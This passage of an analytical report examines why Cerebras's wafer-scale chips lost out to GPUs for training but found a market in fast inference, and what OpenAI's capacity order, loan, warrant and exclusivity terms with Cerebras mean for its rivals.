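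The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the 125 petaflops were a dense rate, the WSE-3 would be ahead of the B200 by a factor of 1.7. But the core design supports the lower figure. The Next Platform reports that each WSE-3 core can process eight 16-bit numbers at once, up from four in the WSE-2. With one multiplication and one addition per number, the WSE-2's 850,000 cores perform 6.8 million FLOP per clock cycle. Its dense peak of 7.5 petaflops therefore implies a clock speed of 1.1 GHz. At that clock speed, the WSE-3's 900,000 wider cores would reach 15.9 petaflops.

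Part of the gap exists because about half of the wafer's area is SRAM, whereas the B200's main memory sits in separate HBM stacks that the 1,600 mm² doesn't include. Excluding that half of the wafer, the B200 would still have 2.3 times the arithmetic per unit of area because of differences in the cores. A GPU's matrix units load a block of numbers and use each one many times. For example, multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 4,096 multiplications but only 512 inputs. Cerebras's small cores read new numbers from memory for almost every operation, and each core has its own control circuits and network connections. This design lets them skip multiplications by zero, but it takes more silicon per multiplication.

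The wafer's memory can deliver about 1.3 bytes per FLOP at the estimated dense peak, compared with about 0.003 for a B200's HBM. Ordinary training can't make much use of the extra bandwidth, so a customer who trains dense models on a wafer is paying for something that matters much more in inference.

### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store one bit. The cell's two halves hold opposite voltages, and it is reliable only if their transistors are closely matched. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller, so engineers can't shrink the cells as much as ordinary logic. The wires that connect each cell also take up space.

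TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7 nm process and 0.021 in its 5 nm process. The main version of its 3 nm process has the same cell size as the 5 nm process, although its logic is about 60 percent denser. A WSE made with that 3 nm process would have room for many more arithmetic circuits but hardly any more memory.

Cerebras probably also chose to increase memory only slightly, from 40 GB on the WSE-2 to 44 GB on the WSE-3. The smaller memory cells of the 5 nm process would have allowed almost 30 percent more memory in the same area, but Cerebras doubled the width of the arithmetic units. HBM capacity can grow further because its stacked DRAM needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit.

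### Existing code

GPUs also had an advantage in software. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its programming platform, in 2007, and researchers have since written a huge amount of software for it. Most AI developers now write in PyTorch, which Cerebras's compiler accepts, so an ordinary model doesn't need much rewriting to run on Cerebras's chips. But the fastest versions of new methods are usually CUDA programs written for particular GPUs. DeepSeek's software for sending tokens to experts is one example. Someone has to rewrite these programs before they can run on other chips.

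Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* cites Danish Faruqui, an industry analyst, who expects that companies may also have to manage Cerebras machines separately from their GPUs, because the machines rely on Cerebras's own software.

This probably discouraged universities and small companies more than the leading labs. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses three kinds of chip. The barrier may also be falling. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI systems developed for both the H100 and Huawei's Ascend chips, although only for small models of up to about a billion parameters.

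### Supply, reuse and the size of the supplier

TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia and Cerebras, and its capacity is limited. A wafer has room for about 72 large dies, enough for 36 B200s. Even if half the dies were faulty, the remaining 18 GPUs would have a dense peak of 45 petaflops, about three times that of a WSE-3, which uses a whole wafer. When wafers are scarce, it makes sense to turn them into GPUs. But GPUs also need HBM, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Cerebras doesn't use HBM, so the shortage should have brought it customers. Supply therefore explains little about why the largest models were trained on GPUs before 2025, when Cerebras had few large customers to serve.

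A stronger reason to choose GPUs was that they could be reused. A company can train a model on them, use them to serve customers, then rent them out or sell them. Lenders also accept them as security, and in 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. The Next Platform pointed out in March 2024 that Cerebras machines couldn't do the high-precision calculations used in much scientific work. At the time, Cerebras's customers used the machines only for training, apart from some unnamed government agencies. A lab with no other model to train after a run would have had expensive machines sitting idle.

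Nvidia's income pays for rapid improvement. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in its fiscal year to January 2025, more than 40 times Cerebras's entire revenue for 2024. The leading suppliers now release new chips about once a year, according to Patel and Singh. Cerebras introduced new chips in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and skipped TSMC's 3 nm process for the WSE-3.

A large order from Cerebras would also have been risky for a lab. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Matching their peak dense throughput would take about 1,050 CS-3s, which at $2.5 million each would cost $2.6 billion, nine times Cerebras's revenue for 2024. At the prices Kundu and colleagues give, the H100 servers would cost about $720 million. The lab would have paid more to a company that had never shown a training run on more than 64 machines, and a delay could have made it miss a whole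 generation of models.

These commercial reasons would have mattered less if the wafer had offered several times as much dense arithmetic per dollar. Anthropic ordered up to a million TPUs from a direct competitor because the price and performance were good enough. The CS-3 cost more per FLOP, so labs had little reason to also accept new software and a small supplier.

### Other chips built for training

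Graphcore, a British start-up, also designed its chips around fast on-chip memory (SRAM), as Cerebras did. Its second-generation chip, introduced in 2020, had 0.9 GB of SRAM and relied on slower DRAM elsewhere in the machine for larger models. Graphcore raised about $700 million but had revenue of only $2.7 million in 2022. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

Intel's Gaudi was much more like a GPU. Intel bought its developer, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in 2019. The chips had HBM and built-in network links, and Intel published results for them in the MLPerf training benchmark. But Intel missed its goal of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024, which its chief executive blamed on the switch between chip generations and software that was hard to use. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell the planned successor.

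Amazon has done better with Trainium. In October 2025 it opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Trainium3, its first 3 nm AI chip, began shipping that December, according to Patel and Singh.

Huawei has trained its own large models on its Ascend chips. In 2025 it presented Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. The training run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times as much as Jais 2 70B. Huawei reported a utilisation above 50 percent. American export rules keep Nvidia's best GPUs out of China, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to get Ascend chips working well.

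Amazon and Huawei, like Google with its TPU, run their own clouds and have large AI workloads, either their own or a close partner's. They can order many chips before any outside customer has tried them, and their engineers write the missing software. Their chips only have to be cheaper than Nvidia's, or available when Nvidia's aren't. Like Nvidia, all three companies also use HBM and link many chips together. Gaudi had those features too, but its owner, Intel, didn't need the chips for itself, and the conventional design wasn't enough. Graphcore had neither a conventional design nor an owner that needed its chips. Cerebras had G42, which bought clusters and trained models on them, but on a far smaller scale than Amazon or Google.

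### Would more money have changed the result?

The best argument for wafer-scale training is that Cerebras never had the chance to show that a cluster of a thousand machines would work, because nobody ordered one. The company's founders write in the prospectus that "the market wasn't ready" for their first two generations. Training was still a specialised skill at the time, and GPUs were not yet the bottleneck.

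Some of the wafer's weaknesses also seem to come from design decisions that a richer company could have changed. Tesla's Dojo tile had far more external bandwidth than a CS-3. Wider arithmetic units and support for lower-precision numbers would have narrowed the gap with GPUs. GPU clusters needed years of work by programmers at many companies to overlap communication with computation, and hardly anyone outside Cerebras did comparable work for the wafer.

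An owner might have paid much less. If OpenAI had merged with Cerebras in 2017, it could have avoided Cerebras's profit margin, as Google does with TPUs. At the estimated $450,000 for its parts, a CS-3 provides about 35 dense petaflops per $1 million, almost exactly what customers get from B200s at Nvidia's prices. But OpenAI would also have had to pay for designing the chips.

Tesla's experience counts against the argument, because the company closed the original Dojo project despite having the money, its own workload and fast links between tiles. More money also would not have made SRAM cells smaller. Stacking DRAM on the wafer could solve the memory problem, but Cerebras doesn't plan to do that until the CS-6.

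Cerebras raised $5.4 billion after fees in its public offering in May 2026, and OpenAI is buying its computing capacity on a large scale, but neither has led to a big training cluster so far. Cerebras presented the CS-4 in August as a machine for fast inference. The newsletter article *Cerebras* reports that when OpenAI released its first model on Cerebras hardware in February, it said that GPUs "remain foundational across our training and inference pipelines".

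## Why did wafer-scale chips find their market in running models?

Generating text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory bandwidth, which wafer-scale chips have plenty of. A wafer can therefore generate an answer for one user many times faster than a GPU, and some customers pay several times the normal price for that speed. GPUs still produce more text per dollar because they can serve many users at once, so wafers are mostly a premium product for people and programs that need fast answers.

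### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the speed of this stage, called prefill, depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the weights again for each token. Decode usually takes most of the time, according to Amazon (2026).

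Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights reads a 10,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer. It runs on a single GPU with a dense peak of 2.5 petaflops and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, roughly a B200. Reading the prompt takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or at least 0.56 seconds. Writing the answer takes only a twentieth as much arithmetic, but the GPU has to read all 140 GB of weights for each of the 500 tokens, which takes almost 9 seconds.

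In general, the speed for a single user can't exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

For this GPU, the limit is (8 × 10^12) / (1.4 × 10^11), or about 57 tokens per second. Engineers can raise it by reducing the bytes read per token or adding bandwidth. Storing the weights in 4 bits raises it to about 230. Splitting each layer over eight GPUs instead, so that they read their shares simultaneously, raises it from 57 to about 460, although the GPUs then lose time combining their results in every layer. Mixture-of-experts models also have a higher limit because they read only some of their weights for each token.

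A WSE-3 reads its SRAM at 21 petabytes per second, so the same formula gives 150,000 tokens per second. At that speed, even the small amount of arithmetic would take longer than reading the weights. No wafer comes close to this limit, because other delays are much longer.

### Four wafers for one model

The 140 GB of weights in a model the size of Llama 3 70B don't fit in the 44 GB of memory on a WSE-3. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras spreads Llama 3 70B over four wafers. Each wafer permanently holds a quarter of the layers and passes its results to the next. Weight streaming, the method Cerebras uses for training, would be far too slow for answering users. Sending 140 GB through a link of 150 gigabytes per second takes almost a second, which is acceptable for a batch of 67,000 training tokens but not for a single token of an answer.

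The activations for one token take up only about 16 kilobytes, so the slow link can carry them easily. However, every transfer between wafers adds a fixed delay, and a larger model needs more wafers and so more transfers per token. A wafer's links are hard to widen because the lithography machine prints the wafer as 84 fields, which must be identical for the wiring to line up across their boundaries. Extra circuits for external links would have to be in every field, including those in the middle of the wafer, where they would take up space and connect to nothing. According to Xie and colleagues, Nvidia's chips have about 130 times as much external bandwidth per millimetre of edge as the wafer.

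The wafers also need memory for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for each token of a conversation and uses for attention. In Llama 3 70B this takes about 0.33 MB per token. Four wafers have 36 GB left after the weights, enough for about 110,000 tokens in total. Xie and colleagues collected some 432,000 requests from coding agents (programs that use a model to write and test software) and found a median length of about 96,300 tokens. The four wafers could hold only one conversation of that length, but they need at least four in progress to keep every wafer busy.

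Smaller number formats and newer models with compact KV caches ease this problem. Cerebras also attaches a server with 6 TB of ordinary memory to each CS-3, which can store the caches of inactive conversations. Even so, Xie and colleagues calculated in May 2026 that running long conversations on DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take 24 CS-3s. For the same money, a customer could buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs with about 100 TB of HBM in total, nearly 100 times the memory on the 24 wafers.

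### Why GPUs are cheaper per token

GPUs use that memory to serve many users with each read of the weights. If the GPU in the earlier example handles 32 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, it reads 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of KV caches to generate one token for every user. Each user gets at most 44 tokens per second instead of 57, but the GPU's total output rises from 57 tokens per second to about 1,400. A company that wants the lowest cost per token will therefore serve as many users at once as its GPUs can hold, and one that wants fast answers will serve fewer.

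Customers will pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast version of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which was initially 2.5 times as fast. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Xie and colleagues, spent 80 percent of its AI budget on this version. Many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. One firm's habits don't prove much about the whole market, but programmers who wait for a model all day have an obvious reason to value speed.

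OpenAI had the same problem with its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Nvidia chips sparked Cerebras deal*, The Decoder's summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI was unhappy with how slowly Nvidia's GPUs generated answers and wanted other hardware for about 10 percent of its future inference. It had no such complaint about training. An OpenAI spokesperson said Nvidia still supplied most of its inference hardware.

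### Speeds measured by researchers

The most detailed independent measurements come from *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research. The researchers wrote their own inference software for the WSE-2 and compared it with vLLM, a widely used program for GPUs, running on a single A100. TSMC makes both chips with its 7 nm process.

Generating a token mostly involves multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers. In tests of basic operations, the WSE-2 wafer did this 606 times as fast as an A100 GPU, using 1/22 of the energy. Reading a prompt involves multiplying two matrices, which the wafer did only 8.3 times as fast as the GPU, using more than three times as much energy. Because the WSE-2 has about 56 times the area of an A100, it was much slower per square millimetre at multiplying two matrices.

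The gain on complete models was smaller than on the matrix-vector operation. With prompts and answers of 4,096 tokens each, the wafer ran Llama 3 8B at 2,480 tokens per second, 32 times as fast as the A100's 78. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the wafer was 39 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.7 times as much energy per token. The wafer's advantage shrank partly because each core has only 48 kilobytes of memory, so He and colleagues had to put different layers on different parts of the wafer, and much of it was idle while a token passed through the rest.

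In generation alone, Llama 3 8B reached 2,700 tokens per second, but the bandwidth formula would allow more than a million. The cores have to combine their partial results after every multiplication, and messages may have to cross hundreds of cores. Using more of the wafer slowed generation from 2,700 tokens per second on a grid of 420 by 420 cores to 2,243 on one of 660 by 660. Software designed for GPUs and adapted to the wafer reached only 15 tokens per second, which means that much of the speed depends on programs written for this chip.

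He and colleagues also extrapolate a speed of 840 tokens per second for Qwen2-72B. The model doesn't fit on a WSE-2, so they timed some of its layers and scaled up the result, leaving out the delays between wafers. The comparison with one A100 is also for a single user. A customer could buy many A100s for the price of a CS-2 and serve far more users, though none would get an answer as quickly.

### Codex-Spark and Ultrafast

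OpenAI released its first model on Cerebras hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on February 12, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. The preview was limited to subscribers to the expensive ChatGPT Pro plan and accepted only text, up to 128,000 tokens at a time. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* describes a demonstration in which Codex-Spark wrote a simple snake game in 9 seconds, while the full model took nearly 43. Part of that difference came from the model's smaller size, which would have made it faster on any chip.

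At these speeds, delays outside the chip start to matter, so OpenAI had to rewrite parts of the software between the user and the model. The changes cut the overhead of each exchange with its servers by 80 percent and the wait for the first token by half. They also help models that run on GPUs.

By the summer, much larger models were running on wafers. *Cerebras Wafer-Scale Chip Shatters Speed Records for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, a website's summary of a VentureBeat article, reports a test with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model. Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read 10,000 tokens, reason about them and write a 500-token answer, while the developer's own service took 163.7 seconds. The developer may have been serving many users on each machine, so the 29-fold difference is weak evidence of how much faster wafers are than GPUs running at full speed.

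On August 13 OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. Cerebras published its own tests the same day. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) also compares Ultrafast with speeds that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured for Anthropic's models.

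| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | one WSE-2 | 2,480 | He and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | one A100 | 78 | He and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | WSE-3 | over 1,000 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | WSE-3 | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | – | about 54 | from OpenAI's ratio |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | – | about 150 | from Er's ratio |
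| Claude Fable 5 | – | about 68 | from Er's ratio |

A wafer can read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol filled 100 wafers, reading all its weights one wafer after another would take 0.2 milliseconds. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, so most of that time must go to arithmetic and to moving data within and between wafers.

Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. On GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, Cerebras found that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If generation was 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, generation took up about 88 percent of the original time. The rest includes reading prompts and running tools. Even infinitely fast generation would then have made the tasks less than nine times as fast. Cerebras also timed Ultrafast on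 the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Ultrafast finished in about 11 hours, and Claude Fable 5 finished in about 78. The two runs used different models and different programs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the chip.

### Too few wafers

OpenAI offered Ultrafast only to selected customers and said it would admit more as capacity grew. According to CNA (2026), Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, told analysts in November that the company didn't have enough capacity for a broad rollout. Cerebras's next machine should help. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect it to double the speed per user at about the same cost per wafer.

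By then OpenAI had announced another Ultrafast service, for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was to generate tokens up to eight times as fast as normal in Codex. On the evening of the announcement, September 29, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that the service was running on Nvidia GPUs with few users per machine, not on Cerebras. Later reports are based on this post, which is reproduced in *Cerebras-Aktie mit 20 Prozent Minus* (2026), an article on the German financial site finanzen.net. SemiAnalysis didn't explain in the post how it knew this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, replied three days later that Cerebras was "a close partner", without mentioning the new model or Nvidia. Cerebras shares lost about 20 percent that week, although early shareholders had also just become free to sell.

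The report is technically plausible. A rack of 72 GPUs, each with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, has a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. By the bandwidth formula, that is enough for about 4,100 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model. Communication between the GPUs would keep the real speed well below that, but they could still run several times faster than usual if their owner accepted a much higher cost per token. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPUs can also provide a very fast service, and OpenAI can use them when it can't get enough wafers.

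### Splitting the work between two kinds of chip

Wafers are much better at generating tokens than at reading prompts. By the earlier estimates, B200s provide about six times as much dense arithmetic per dollar as CS-3s. While a wafer reads a long prompt, it is doing work that GPUs could do more cheaply, and it isn't generating tokens.

Cerebras has therefore begun to combine its machines with other companies' chips, an arrangement known as disaggregated inference. A GPU or similar chip processes the prompt, produces the KV cache and sends it over a network to the wafers, which generate the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model and a 10,000-token prompt, the cache is about 3.3 GB. Four wafers could receive it in about 6 milliseconds if each took the part for its own layers, so their low external bandwidth is not a serious obstacle here.

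Amazon, the first large partner, announced a service in March 2026 in which its Trainium chips process the prompts and CS-3s generate the answers. Amazon expected each CS-3 to produce many more tokens once it no longer had to process prompts.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, followed in July. Its Helios racks were to process prompts in Cerebras's own data centres, with the service due in the second half of the year. The companies forecast that the combination would generate up to five times as many tokens per second per watt (Investing News Network, 2026). In November Feldman said that Cerebras's cloud was already using AMD's GPUs to process prompts.

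On December 1, 2026, Cerebras announced a similar agreement with Nvidia, the company it had spent a decade trying to displace. Nvidia's GB300 racks process the prompts, CS-3s generate the tokens, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two systems. The companies plan to offer the combined system in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year and have begun installing it in customers' data centres. In 2027 they intend to combine Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and CS-5. Data centre operators will be able to move GPUs between processing prompts and other work as demand changes.

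The agreements make Cerebras's machines easier to sell, because a customer can add wafers to a data centre full of GPUs instead of choosing one or the other. They also let Nvidia and AMD earn money from some of Cerebras's growth.

### Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology

Nvidia had already found another way to offer fast inference. In December 2025 it signed a $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq, a start-up whose chips also keep the model in SRAM, and hired Groq's chip designers. The Decoder reports that the deal ended OpenAI's negotiations with Groq, and that Cerebras had turned down a takeover offer from Nvidia. The newsletter article *Cerebras* reports that within weeks Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said SRAM designs could be "insanely fast" for some work but argued that flexible GPUs made more economic sense in shared data centres.

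Groq's chips are ordinary dies with about 0.5 GB of SRAM each. The 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits needs at least 280 of them, but only four wafers. Each chip has 9.6 terabits per second of external bandwidth, though, eight times as much as a whole WSE-3, so hundreds of them can share the work within a layer. Xie and colleagues say that Nvidia plans to stack more SRAM on a later version. Cerebras would find stacking harder because it would have to bond an entire second wafer to the first.

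Nvidia now sells Groq's technology in racks called Groq 3 LPX. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq itself plans to use these racks. The engineers suing the board claim that the deal gave Nvidia the chip and the team behind it, and that the board withheld billions of dollars from other shareholders.

Nvidia can therefore offer customers fast generation with or without Cerebras. OpenAI also has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found that Jalapeño outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several open models. Cerebras entered the market for fast inference early, but it has strong competitors there.

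### Could faster inference speed up training?

Training now includes a lot of inference, because developers usually finish a model with reinforcement learning. In each step, the model writes answers to a batch of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the weights before the next batch. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts a typical batch for a 32-billion-parameter model at about 8,000 answers.

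Generating the answers often takes longer than training on them. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained several open models on programming tasks. In one run, 192 GPUs generated answers for 64 that did the training, and the 64 still waited 30 percent of the time. In another, the training GPUs waited 74 percent of the time, partly because the problems were too easy. When all the answers to a problem are correct, there is no difference between them to learn from, so the software discards them.

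Fireworks AI's *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale* puts generation at 70 to 80 percent of the total time when training and generation alternate. Fireworks sells inference for this purpose, so it benefits from a high figure. If the share is 75 percent, generating answers ten times as fast would make each step about three times as fast, and even instant generation would make it only four times as fast.

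Reinforcement learning needs thousands of answers at once, and GPUs do this kind of work efficiently. *ReFlow* (2026) stresses high throughput over large batches, meaning the total number of tokens rather than the speed of each answer. For the same budget, a lab would probably get more answers from GPUs than from wafer-scale chips. OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs provide "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage".

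Wafers might be more useful for the longest answers, which can hold up a whole training step. An answer of 32,000 tokens takes about ten minutes at 54 tokens per second but only 43 seconds at 750. In the first run by Chen and colleagues, the software dealt with slow answers by starting more than it needed and discarding 60 percent of them. A lab could instead generate the longest answers on wafers and the rest on GPUs. Copying the updated weights to the wafers after each step would take about a quarter of a second, with 35 GB on each of four wafers. However, many labs already reduce the waiting in software by letting training continue with answers from a slightly older version of the model.

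No one seems to have published an example of using wafers to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The closest is *Building Instant RL Loops with Meta Llama Tools and Cerebras* (Kim, 2025), a Cerebras blog post that describes using fast inference to improve prompts and produce training examples. Kim calls these workflows "RL-style", but they don't update a model's weights through reinforcement learning. The developers of Jais 2 had wafers available but switched to Nvidia GPUs for the reinforcement learning stage.

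OpenAI's researchers use Ultrafast to search for information, query data and summarise results, and OpenAI says they can now run several rounds of some experiments in a day instead of one overnight. This could speed up the development of new models even if no wafers are used for training. OpenAI may also be using wafers for reinforcement learning without having announced it, but as long as Cerebras can't supply enough of them for Ultrafast's paying customers, that would be an expensive way to generate training data.

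## What do OpenAI's contracts with Cerebras give it, and what is left to its rivals?

OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for running its models. Cerebras cannot sell certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors, which it has not publicly named, until an undisclosed date. The size of the order may shut out rivals more effectively than this ban, because Cerebras has promised OpenAI many times more machines than it was operating when it went public. But rivals can get fast inference elsewhere, and the order is about 3 percent of the chip capacity OpenAI has announced.

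### What OpenAI ordered

OpenAI and Cerebras signed their main contract, a master relationship agreement, in December 2025. A heavily redacted copy is an exhibit to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), an early version of its share prospectus. Cerebras must provide 250 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, another 250 by the end of 2027 and the last 250 by the end of 2028. OpenAI rents each block for three or four years and can extend the rental to five years at most.

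The megawatts measure the electrical power the machines draw. A CS-3 uses about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would power about 30,000 of them, or somewhat fewer counting the servers around them. OpenAI can also order more capacity for 2029 and 2030, on terms at least as good as those for the first 750 megawatts. Cerebras removed the amounts from the published agreement, but Claw Times, a news site that cites CNBC, reports that they total 1.25 gigawatts.

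Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (January 2026) valued the deal at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with it. In its final prospectus in May, Cerebras valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion. The published agreement leaves out the fees, so it doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI would pay $20 billion for several years' use of 30,000 CS-3 machines, or about $670,000 each. The parts for each machine cost an estimated $450,000, and Cerebras also has to keep the machines running, so its profit on the contract could be small. The short seller Culper alleges that the wafers wear out after about two years. If so, Cerebras would presumably have to replace them during the rental, which would reduce its profit further.

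### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest to speed up manufacturing and construction. According to the prospectus, Cerebras will repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting after it delivers the first 250 megawatts. It can also repay in services. Cerebras' first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that it had already deducted $21.6 million of bills from the loan by the end of March.

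OpenAI's loan to Cerebras is unusually well protected. The money went into a separate bank account, which Cerebras may use only for purposes listed in the agreement. OpenAI can take control of the account if certain events occur, or if the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI. If the agreement ends in this way, OpenAI can also demand repayment and have Cerebras hand over whatever it bought with the loan.

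Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, in return for its business. The warrant covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. At the public offering price of $185, the shares were worth $6.2 billion. They would make up about 13 percent of the company if nobody else exercised options or warrants, and about 11 percent if everyone did.

OpenAI gets all the shares in its warrant only if it buys 2 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model. That equals the original 750 megawatts plus all the options Claw Times reports, so OpenAI would have to use every option.

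The warrant works like a volume discount. At the same price per megawatt as the first 750 megawatts, 2 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion, and shares worth $6.2 billion would return 12 percent of that. The discount grows with Cerebras's share price. Investors paid about $89 a share in a private funding round in the first quarter of 2026. At that price, the same shares would have been worth $3 billion.

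OpenAI's order probably helped to raise the price of Cerebras's shares in its public offering. On May 4, Cerebras planned to sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. A week later it increased the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, and on May 13 it set the final price at $185. This valued the company at about $40 billion, nearly 80 times its 2025 revenue.

### Which rivals may Cerebras not serve?

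The agreement has an exclusivity section that binds both companies. During an "Exclusivity Period", Cerebras "will not directly or indirectly" do certain things involving OpenAI's "Named Competitors". Cerebras redacted the prohibited activities, the competitors' names and the period's end date, so the ban could last one year or the whole contract. It applies only while OpenAI is not in material breach of the agreement.

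In a risk warning in its final prospectus, Cerebras tells investors that some customer agreements, including OpenAI's, stop it from "supporting, collaborating with, and/or selling certain products and services to certain named competitors". The ban therefore covers more than sales, but only for certain products and companies. Anthropic and Google are the obvious candidates, though Cerebras has not confirmed that either is named.

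American rules let a company remove terms from a published contract if they are confidential and not material, and Cerebras relied on these rules. But it also warns investors that the restrictions may keep it from working with leading technology companies and limit its growth. An investor estimating Cerebras's future sales would want to know whether Anthropic can become a customer.

OpenAI made a matching promise about Cerebras's competitors, also with the details removed. OpenAI has continued to buy chips from Nvidia and to develop its own, so either the promise doesn't cover Nvidia or it restricts something narrower than buying chips. Cerebras's promise to OpenAI could be just as narrow.

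The hardest case is Amazon, which plans to offer Cerebras machines in its own data centres and is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. If Amazon ran an Anthropic model on those machines, Cerebras would be serving Anthropic indirectly. The words "directly or indirectly" suggest that OpenAI's lawyers considered such arrangements, but whether the agreement prevents this one depends on the missing text.

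### How a large order can shut out rivals

A buyer can exclude its rivals without any ban if it reserves most of what a supplier can make. Suppose Cerebras can install K megawatts by a certain date and has promised Q of them to OpenAI. If it serves OpenAI first, other customers can have at most

K − Q.

If K is smaller than Q, nothing is left for OpenAI's rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff found signs of the same effect in the cloud market, where partnerships with large labs had used up scarce GPUs.

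Cerebras has good reason to put OpenAI first. Each block of 250 megawatts is worth about $6.7 billion, whereas all its customers apart from G42 and MBZUAI spent a combined $71 million in 2025. If Cerebras delivers late or the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement, and Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. Making a smaller customer wait is much less risky for Cerebras.

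The order may also increase supply, because Cerebras can use the loan and promised revenue to build capacity it could not otherwise afford. If OpenAI doesn't renew, other customers could then rent those machines. A large order therefore hurts rivals most in the early years, while production is still catching up.

### Can Cerebras deliver?

In May 2026, Cerebras was running the equivalent of about 800 CS-3s for all its customers, which would draw 20 megawatts. The first 250 megawatts for OpenAI require about 10,000 machines by the end of the year, more than twelve times as many. In the formula above, K would have to grow from 20 to more than 250 megawatts in under eight months before anyone else could get new capacity.

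Based on Xie and colleagues' estimate, the parts for 10,000 CS-3s would cost $4.5 billion, and those for all 30,000 would cost $13.5 billion. The public offering and OpenAI's loan together brought in $6.4 billion, less than half the cost of the full order. The CS-4 could reduce the cost if the agreement lets Cerebras supply it. Its wafers run twice as fast on about twice the power, so Cerebras would need half as many per megawatt.

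Cerebras has an order backlog of $26.1 billion, about 51 times its 2025 revenue. Its quarterly revenue fell from $193.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $180.1 million in the second, according to the investment research firm Sacra. At that rate, it would take 35 years to work through the backlog. But revenue from cloud and other services, which includes the service for OpenAI, rose from $82.8 million to $126 million over the same period, so the fall in total revenue does not mean that Cerebras is installing fewer machines.

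Data centres are probably a bigger obstacle than wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC would charge about $200 million for 10,000 wafers, a small part of the total cost. The machines need buildings with a great deal of power and liquid cooling, and many existing ones would need extensive conversion. In its prospectus, Cerebras describes very high demand for such space, inexperienced developers, and past disputes with data centre companies over delays and other problems. The agreement also limits how many sites Cerebras may use for each block, so it can't make up a block from many small ones.

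Cerebras could still run short of wafers. It depends on TSMC alone to make them and has no long-term commitment from it, so larger customers could persuade TSMC to give them the capacity instead.

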